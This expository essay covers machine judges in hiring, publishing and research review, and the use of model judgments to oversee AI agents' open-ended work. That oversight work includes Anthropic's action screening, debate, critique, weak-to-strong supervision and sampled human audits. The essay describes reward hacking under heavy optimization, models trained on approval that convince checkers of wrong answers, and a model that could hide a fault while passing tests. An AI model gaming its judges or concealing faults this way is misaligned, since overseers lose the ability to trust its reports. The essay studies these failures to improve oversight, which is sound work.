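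A drawback of independent judges is that a weak story can succeed if just one of the ten likes it. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modeled a market with many firms and found that when firms judge candidates independently, the market selects the best ones if very large errors are rare, but selects almost at random if such errors are common.

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared system may stop exploring. If a hiring site ranks a profile low after a few recruiters skip it, nobody learns whether the person was any good. Original work is especially vulnerable. If every magazine's judge ranks an unfamiliar kind of story low, no readers see it, so there is no record of their response that could be used to correct the judge.

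### Evidence from real decisions

There is little evidence from actual use in admissions, publishing, funding and peer review. "La Caixa" screens grant proposals with language models, but one funder's practice can't show what happens when several funders rely on the same judge. The best data on repeated decisions come from hiring.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position compares their play with that of current employees. The models rejected 42% of applications on average. If the models rejected applicants independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. In fact, 10% were. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, which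 was also more than chance would predict.

For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess may be distinctive to assessment by a single vendor.

The contrast is weaker than it appears. The earlier experiment used invented applicants designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little difference in merit to agree about. The applicants in the vendor's data were real and varied. Some of them may have been unsuited to many of the jobs they sought, and several human recruiters might also have rejected the same people. The vendor also reused each person's game results for almost a year, so its models had much the same information each time.

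The vendor's models did not all make the same recommendations. In a simulation where 939 sampled applicants applied everywhere, at least 52 of the 495 models recommended each applicant. But applicants would still need to apply for about 25 related positions to be nearly certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. These models score gameplay and are not language models, so the results suggest, but do not measure, how a shared supplier could affect writers or researchers.

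*Monocultural Biases* (2026) notes that discrimination against Black applicants in the earlier experiment varied greatly from one employer to another. An applicant who met bias at one company could therefore find fairer treatment elsewhere. If employers replaced their recruiters with language models that had the same bias, applicants would have fewer of those alternatives.

### When agreement reflects merit

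Human gatekeepers share tastes too, so the fair comparison for machine judges is with them rather than with ten independent judges. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers overrated attractive candidates and underrated those with foreign accents. Readers from similar writing programs may also have learned similar values, and listeners in the online music market followed one another's downloads.

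Judges may also agree because they have noticed the same strengths. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) had three language models judge analogies and blends of ideas. One of the researchers then rated 60 of the items without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with the majority verdict on 66% of 150 judgments. Agreement was 75% when the models were unanimous, which implies that it was only 50% when they were split. This is a limited check, because it relies on one person who used the same rubric as the models.

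Stronger models may converge for the same reason, since Liu and colleagues found that they agreed more with experts about research ideas. Judges that each move closer to the experts will also move closer to one another, so rising agreement among new models isn't a bad sign in itself. In the same study, the experts and the machine judges both agreed least about soundness, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the ideas rather than in something peculiar to machine taste.

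### Varied judges, local judges and lotteries

The obvious remedy is to use several different models, but current models may not differ enough. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on a task with known answers and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of *k* judges whose errors correlate at *φ* is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. For nine judges this gives 2.2, and for any number of judges with the same correlation it never exceeds 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

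Combining judges from different companies or with different designs helps less than one might hope. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that juries drawn from several model families still did worse than independent votes would have. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge built differently from a language model gave 83 confident answers that contradicted the label, and the median verdict of three language models matched its answer in 82 of those cases. Either the judges share a blind spot or some of the labels are wrong. Combining the judges did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven tests.

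Even a good jury solves only part of the problem, because magazines that all rely on its verdicts still follow one taste. To widen what gets published, different magazines need judges with different preferences. Rewording the prompt probably won't create them, since many of the models' choices of research direction stayed the same when the prompt was reworded.

Fitting judges to different communities is more promising. Zhao and colleagues gave their judge examples of expert verdicts on similar drafts, along with research suggestions from human-written reviews. They report that its rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Versions built on GPT, Claude and Llama also improved. But most of the original disagreement was about where to rank the human drafts, so the judge may mainly have learned to rank those higher without learning the experts' taste more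 broadly.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that such a judge could entrench mainstream styles and fashionable topics. A judge that copies one group of experts replaces a machine's taste with that group's, and using it everywhere would produce just as much uniformity. Variety requires a separate judge for each group. Some evidence suggests these judges would differ, since the models that Gong and colleagues trained on management journals did much worse at placing papers from other social sciences. But small communities may have too few recorded choices to train a judge, and each judge would inherit its community's prejudices.

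Partial lotteries don't require a new judge. Hedden and Raghavan discuss Kathleen Creel's proposal that each firm add some randomness to its own decisions. Ten magazines that share a judge could each accept the top 10% of stories and then draw another 10% at random from the next 30%. A story in that band would have a one-in-three chance at each magazine, and only about 2% of such stories would be rejected by all ten. The share of all stories rejected everywhere would drop from 80% to just over 60%.

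The lottery would lose little quality wherever the judge can't rank the middle band reliably, just as AI reviewers couldn't tell conference talks from posters. It would also show readers some stories the judge had ranked lower, and the readers' responses could help correct the judge. Each magazine would have to hold its own draw, because a common draw would give all ten the same winners. The lottery wouldn't help stories in the bottom 60%, so if the judge's taste has pushed a whole kind of story down there, the magazines would have to include some of those stories in the draw as well.

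## Using machine judgments to oversee open-ended AI work

A company whose AI agents write research plans, analyses and experiment reports runs short of people to read them. It could limit how much the agents produce, but it usually wants the output, so it needs some way to judge work that nobody has time to read.

### More output than people can read

Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that by August 2026 its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

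Anthropic also screens every action its agents try to take. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports more than a billion screening decisions in August, of which about one in 47,000 blocked the action. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take about 17,000 people a month of full-time work. Judging the quality of a research plan takes much longer than deciding whether to permit an action.

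Anthropic has also used machine judgments to measure this change. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from about 1% in March. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The accuracy of this estimate matters a lot because Anthropic published it to inform the public as it considers whether AI development should slow down.

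The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and there is no ground truth for who led a piece of research. If an engineer suggests an experiment and Claude designs, runs and interprets it, two careful people could disagree about whether the engineer or Claude led. A model might overrate its own part, or underrate it if it learned in training to give people the credit. The rise is more reliable evidence than either percentage alone if the same model rated all the work. If a newer model rated the later work, the change of model could account for part of the rise. Having the newer model rate the March work again would show whether it did.

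Asking the staff instead has its own problems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions (METR, 2026). METR later studied the company with much more access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations a permanent place inside the company. They could rate a sample of the same work and compare their ratings with the model's.

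### Is judging easier than producing?

Overseeing work by judging it assumes that people can recognize good work they could not have produced. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, argued in 2022 that experience supports this, because in nearly every field of research and development it is much easier to verify work than to generate it. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, argued similarly that year that buyers can tell a good smartphone from a bad one without being able to build either, and that a reviewer can assess in hours a paper that took months. He expected alignment research to be easier to check than to do as well, so that AI could do more and more of it while people checked the results.

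Reviewers don't have to be right every time for this view to hold. Often only one person needs to recognize a good idea before others can test it and build on it. Overseers can also ask for work that is easy to check, such as an experiment they can rerun, and reject anything they can't follow.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that verification is not easier than generation in general. Computer science has clear examples of this. Writing a program that stops is easy, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. Checking is easy when one example settles the matter, as when a key opens a lock, but hard when the checker has to establish that something is absent, such as a security hole in a large piece of software.

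Wentworth also doubted that shoppers are such good judges. A portable air conditioner with a single hose blows indoor air out of the window, which draws warm air in from outside, and he argued that most buyers never notice the loss. Christiano disputed how large the loss is. In alignment, Wentworth worries that a client who doesn't understand a problem can't tell whether a contractor has solved it. The most dangerous errors may be ones nobody knows to look for, and a model that has learned to hide a fault could pass the same tests as a model without one.

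The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), argues that some kinds of research are easier to check than others. Checking is fairly easy when success can be measured. Experiments that need interpretation are harder to judge, and reviewers have the least to check against in conceptual work, such as an argument about how a far more capable system would behave. Carlsmith also distinguishes judging the output from judging the process that produced it. An overseer who can't assess an argument might still learn from the model's behavior elsewhere, or from its internal workings, whether the model was trying to mislead.

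Some of this disagreement is about what "easier" means. If a paper takes 400 hours to write and four to review, reviewing takes a hundredth of the time. Once an agent can write the paper in one hour, reviewing takes four times as long as writing, although the reviewer's task hasn't changed. Careful assessment of real work is also laborious. Hong and colleagues found that grading models on Epoch AI's own tasks took more effort than running most standard benchmarks.

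Reviewing can also take little effort and still be inaccurate. Gong and colleagues cite a synthesis of 48 studies in which the chance-corrected agreement between peer reviewers was only 0.17. Experts' scores for research ideas hardly predicted how the ideas fared after researchers spent about 100 hours carrying each one out. So although judging a finished project may be much easier than producing it, as Christiano and Leike say, judging a plan may require carrying it out. Overseers therefore have a reason to ask AI systems for small, completed experiments rather than ambitious proposals.

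According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has also tested Claude internally on smaller decisions, by taking hard moments from real research sessions and checking whether Claude's choice of what to do next improved on the researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article also describes these scores as how often Claude "matched" the human's judgment. The difference matters because agreement can be counted automatically, whereas a person or a model has to judge the two steps to determine whether Claude's was better.

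### What changes when a verdict becomes a reward

Comparing a machine judge with an expert panel shows how well they agree on the sampled work. If developers then train a model on the judge's verdicts, the model will produce different work, and that agreement may no longer hold.

Part of the change is statistical. Suppose the judge's scores correlate with the panel's ratings at 0.6, and a foundation's assistant has a model write 16 versions of a research plan and keeps the one the judge scores highest. On average, that version is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale, but only 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 above it on the panel's. The plan has improved, but the judge's score exaggerates the improvement.

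Training can also weaken the correlation itself. Suppose the judge gives higher scores to plans that mention a control experiment. In the original sample, plans that mentioned one were usually well designed. After enough training, every plan mentions one, even where it makes no sense, so the mention no longer helps distinguish good plans from bad ones.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this happens. They let a large reward model play the part of the human raters and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then used a smaller model to choose the best of *n* answers, and tracked what the large model thought of the chosen ones. The true gain, as the large model scored it, followed

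*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*) measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers. The constant *α* sets the initial benefit, and *β* sets how fast the judge's errors eat into it. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
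| 8,000 | 2.83 | 0.83 |

The judge's own score rises with each row of the table. Someone relying only on that score would choose from 8,000 answers and get a worse one than if they had chosen from 16. In Gao's experiments, larger judges trained on more data delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Real readers show the same reversal. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang and others at OpenAI optimized summaries of Reddit posts against a reward model and had people compare the results. People liked the summaries better after moderate optimization but less after heavy optimization, when the reward model's predictions were eventually negatively correlated with their choices.

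Such errors could build up if the trained model later judges or trains its successor. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is concerned that rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less well understood if AI systems developed their successors entirely by themselves.

### Fresh human ratings of creative and research work

Detecting such a divergence requires new human ratings at several points during training. Of the recent experiments on writing and research that collected new ratings, most compared only two points or used the judge to select work rather than to train a model.

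In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu trained a reward model on professional writers' edits of AI text, then used it to pick among candidate revisions. Experts preferred the selected text 66% of the time, and they agreed more often as the gap in the reward model's scores grew, with 72% agreement when the gap exceeded one point. But selecting from a handful of revisions applies much less optimization pressure than training does, so the result doesn't show that the reward model would remain reliable over thousands of training steps.

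In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, published that year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans. The reward came from a frozen copy of the original model, which graded each plan against a rubric drawn from a published paper. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals. This is good evidence that the reward captured something experts value. It can't show whether the experts would have liked a version from earlier in training even more. It also doesn't show that the plans work, since the experts judged the plans and not the results of carrying them out.

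Training models to win human approval can also make that approval a less reliable sign of quality. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and others trained models on reading and programming questions with rewards based on human preferences. The models became more convincing to people who had a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming ones. The researchers could detect this because the questions had correct answers, whereas the same change in a model writing research plans would have looked like an improvement.

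### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues used Scientific Judge, their citation predictor, as the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. During training, Scientific Thinker wrote several ideas for each of 4,000 papers, and the judge compared them in a round-robin tournament to set the rewards. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on whether the trained or the untrained model had proposed the idea with higher potential impact.

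| Model and the judge that rewarded it | Wins on 200 papers, January–July 2025 | Wins on 200 papers, August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 30B model, Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30B model, same judge without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4B model, Scientific Judge | 76.5% | 76.0% |

No human ratings accompany these win rates. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on language models to evaluate the ideas, and that nobody tested the ideas by experiment.

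On the earlier papers, rewards from a judge that had learned nothing from citations still brought the larger model to 73%, about three quarters of the gain over an even split that the citation-trained judge produced. The untrained judge may already have had some sense of impact. But training may also have taught the model to write proposals that language models like, and the three language models that voted would have trouble noticing this, because machine judges share errors. The citation training did add something the voters recognized, since the model won the vote on 17 more of the 200 earlier papers and 25 more of the 200 later ones.

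The larger model's average win rate against the three voters' own ideas rose from 30% to 54%. Because the voters were also the opponents, a preference for their own work would have lowered Scientific Thinker's win rate, while a preference for a polished machine style might have raised it. A blind comparison of the same ideas by human researchers could show how much of the gain remains. Carrying out a few of the ideas would be an even better test.

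Some reward designs are harder to exploit than others. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a model to write long-term research proposals, with GPT-4.1 as a judge. Their reward splits a proposal into separate ideas and scores their distance from earlier work, their feasibility and their relevance. It averages the scores for distance and relevance but uses the lowest score for feasibility. If three phases of a project score 9, 9 and 2 for feasibility, the project scores 2 instead of the average of 6.7, which would let easy phases make up for an impossible one.

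Kargupta and colleagues report gains of up to 32 percentage points in predicted impact and 66 in originality. The originality gain is partly to be expected, because the system was rewarded for distance from earlier work. Predicted impact is a forecast, so it needs the same kind of checking as any other judgment.

### Debate, critique and weaker supervisors

Another approach is to help the human judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who won. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so a person could reach the right verdict on a question too difficult to answer alone.

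Experiments on questions with known answers have been encouraging. In 2023 Julian Michael and others had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. That year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser, but it beat letting the judge answer alone much less consistently.

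A debater can often settle a question about a story by quoting it, but no quotation can prove that a research direction is promising. A 2025 study by Salman Rahman and others tested judges on disputed claims about COVID-19, which are somewhat closer to open questions, though it still marked the judges against settled answers. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% over a single adviser. The improvement was 15% for people who held mainstream beliefs and only 5% for skeptics, so prior commitments probably limit what a debate can do. Researchers asked to judge a rival school's proposal might respond similarly.

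Success is hard to define for a question with no settled answer. If ten people judge a proposal separately and agree more after hearing a debate, they may understand it better, or one debater may have persuaded them all of the same mistake. Researchers could hold debates about ideas before anyone carries them out, then check whether the verdicts predict the results better than ordinary reviews do.

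A machine judge can be given the more limited task of pointing out specific flaws instead of rating the work as a whole. A person may be unable to say how good an analysis is overall but still able to confirm that it ignores half the data. In 2022 William Saunders and others at OpenAI used models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they failed to describe, so when a model reports no flaws, that is weak evidence that the work is sound.

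The most discouraging result for open-ended work comes from a 2023 experiment in which Collin Burns and others at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two the strong model recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong one scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of 20 points, or 75%. The strong models often recovered a good part of the gap on language tasks with correct answers, but usually only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Of the three kinds of task in the study, this one is the closest to judging quality, and the method did worst on it. The models are now old, and newer ones could behave differently.

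### Auditing a sample

An overseer can learn a lot from a small number of human checks if the sample is random. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 research reports, and a machine judge gives them an average score of 7.1 out of 10. Experts rate 200 randomly chosen reports without seeing the judge's scores. Their ratings average 0.9 points lower than the judge's scores for the same reports, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5.

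corrected average = 7.1 − 0.9 = 6.2

standard error = 1.5 / √200 ≈ 0.11

The experts' average for all 10,000 reports would therefore probably fall between 6.0 and 6.4. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference.

How much the judge helps depends on how well its scores track the experts' ratings. If the experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 2.0, averaging 200 of them without the judge would give a standard error of 0.14. Reaching 0.11 that way would take about 356 ratings, 156 more than the company needs with the judge. If the judge tracked the experts badly, the differences between its scores and their ratings could vary more than the ratings themselves, and the company would do better to ignore the judge.

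The correction removes the judge's average bias relative to the panel, but not the panel's own errors. If confident prose leads the experts to overrate the reports by half a point, the true figure is 5.7, and rating all 10,000 reports would make the estimate more precise but still half a point too high.

The average bias of 0.9 is also a poor guide to the error in any single report's score. The experts might give a report that the judge scored 7.1 anything from about 3 to 9. Subtracting 0.9 from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The bias is also unlikely to be the same at every score, because machine judges tend to bunch their scores together. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, the judge overrates its lowest-scoring tenth of reports by about 1.6 points and its highest-scoring tenth by only about 0.2. A company that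 wanted to set a pass mark would need to rate extra reports near that mark.

An audit of this size usually misses rare faults. If ten of the 10,000 reports contain invented data, there is an 82% chance that none of them is among the 200. Finding them takes a targeted search, such as rerunning the analyses or checking whether the data files exist.

The company also has to repeat the audit whenever the agents or the judge change. Suppose it trains the agents on the judge's verdicts and the judge's average rises from 7.1 to 7.8. If a new sample of 200 shows the gap has grown from 0.9 to 1.6, the experts' average is still 6.2, and the training has raised the judge's scores without improving the work. By comparing two such samples, the company can detect a real change of about 0.3 points.

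Anthropic could check its 26% figure in much the same way. If every task counted equally, people could rate 200 randomly chosen tasks and estimate the share to within about six percentage points. That is enough to confirm a large rise since March, but not to distinguish 26% from 22%.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

An overseer can learn the average from an audit, but someone still has to decide what to do with each report. In one common arrangement, the machine judge decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. This works only if the judge is right more often when it is more confident.

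This held in all eight social sciences for the models that Gong and colleagues trained to predict journal tiers. Accuracy on the most confident tenth of verdicts ranged from 82% in political science to 100% in psychology. In the best-calibrated version, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about nine percentage points on average. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, had an average gap of 63 points and was right only 32% of the time. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 95%, so a company that referred only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would refer almost none.

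Evaluators can also refer a pair of responses for further review when the judge's verdict changes with the order in which they are presented, or refer cases on which several models disagree. However, looking for disagreement won't reveal errors the models share.

Even a well-calibrated judge may save little work. If the foundation accepts only the most confident tenth of the judge's verdicts on its 200 proposals, people still have to read the other 180.

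Referral also assumes that people do better than the machine on the cases that are hard for the machine. Even if the best trained model in management had been right on all of the tenth of cases where it was most confident, it would still have been right on about 55% of the rest, while individual experts were right on 36% of the whole set. Sending the rest to single experts could easily have lowered the measured accuracy, and the experts' confidence did not show which of their answers were right. The experts may have been judging something more important than journal tier, but the foundation can't assume this. It could ask two or three reviewers to judge some of the referred proposals separately, without seeing the machine's score, and check whether they agree more than chance would predict.

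Work that a model has learned to write for a particular judge will tend to get high scores, possibly with high confidence, so a rule that refers only uncertain verdicts to reviewers can miss the reports that most need checking. Reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of confident verdicts, unmarked and mixed in with the uncertain ones. If they check 100 confident verdicts and find no mistakes, the true error rate among such verdicts could still be as high as 3%.
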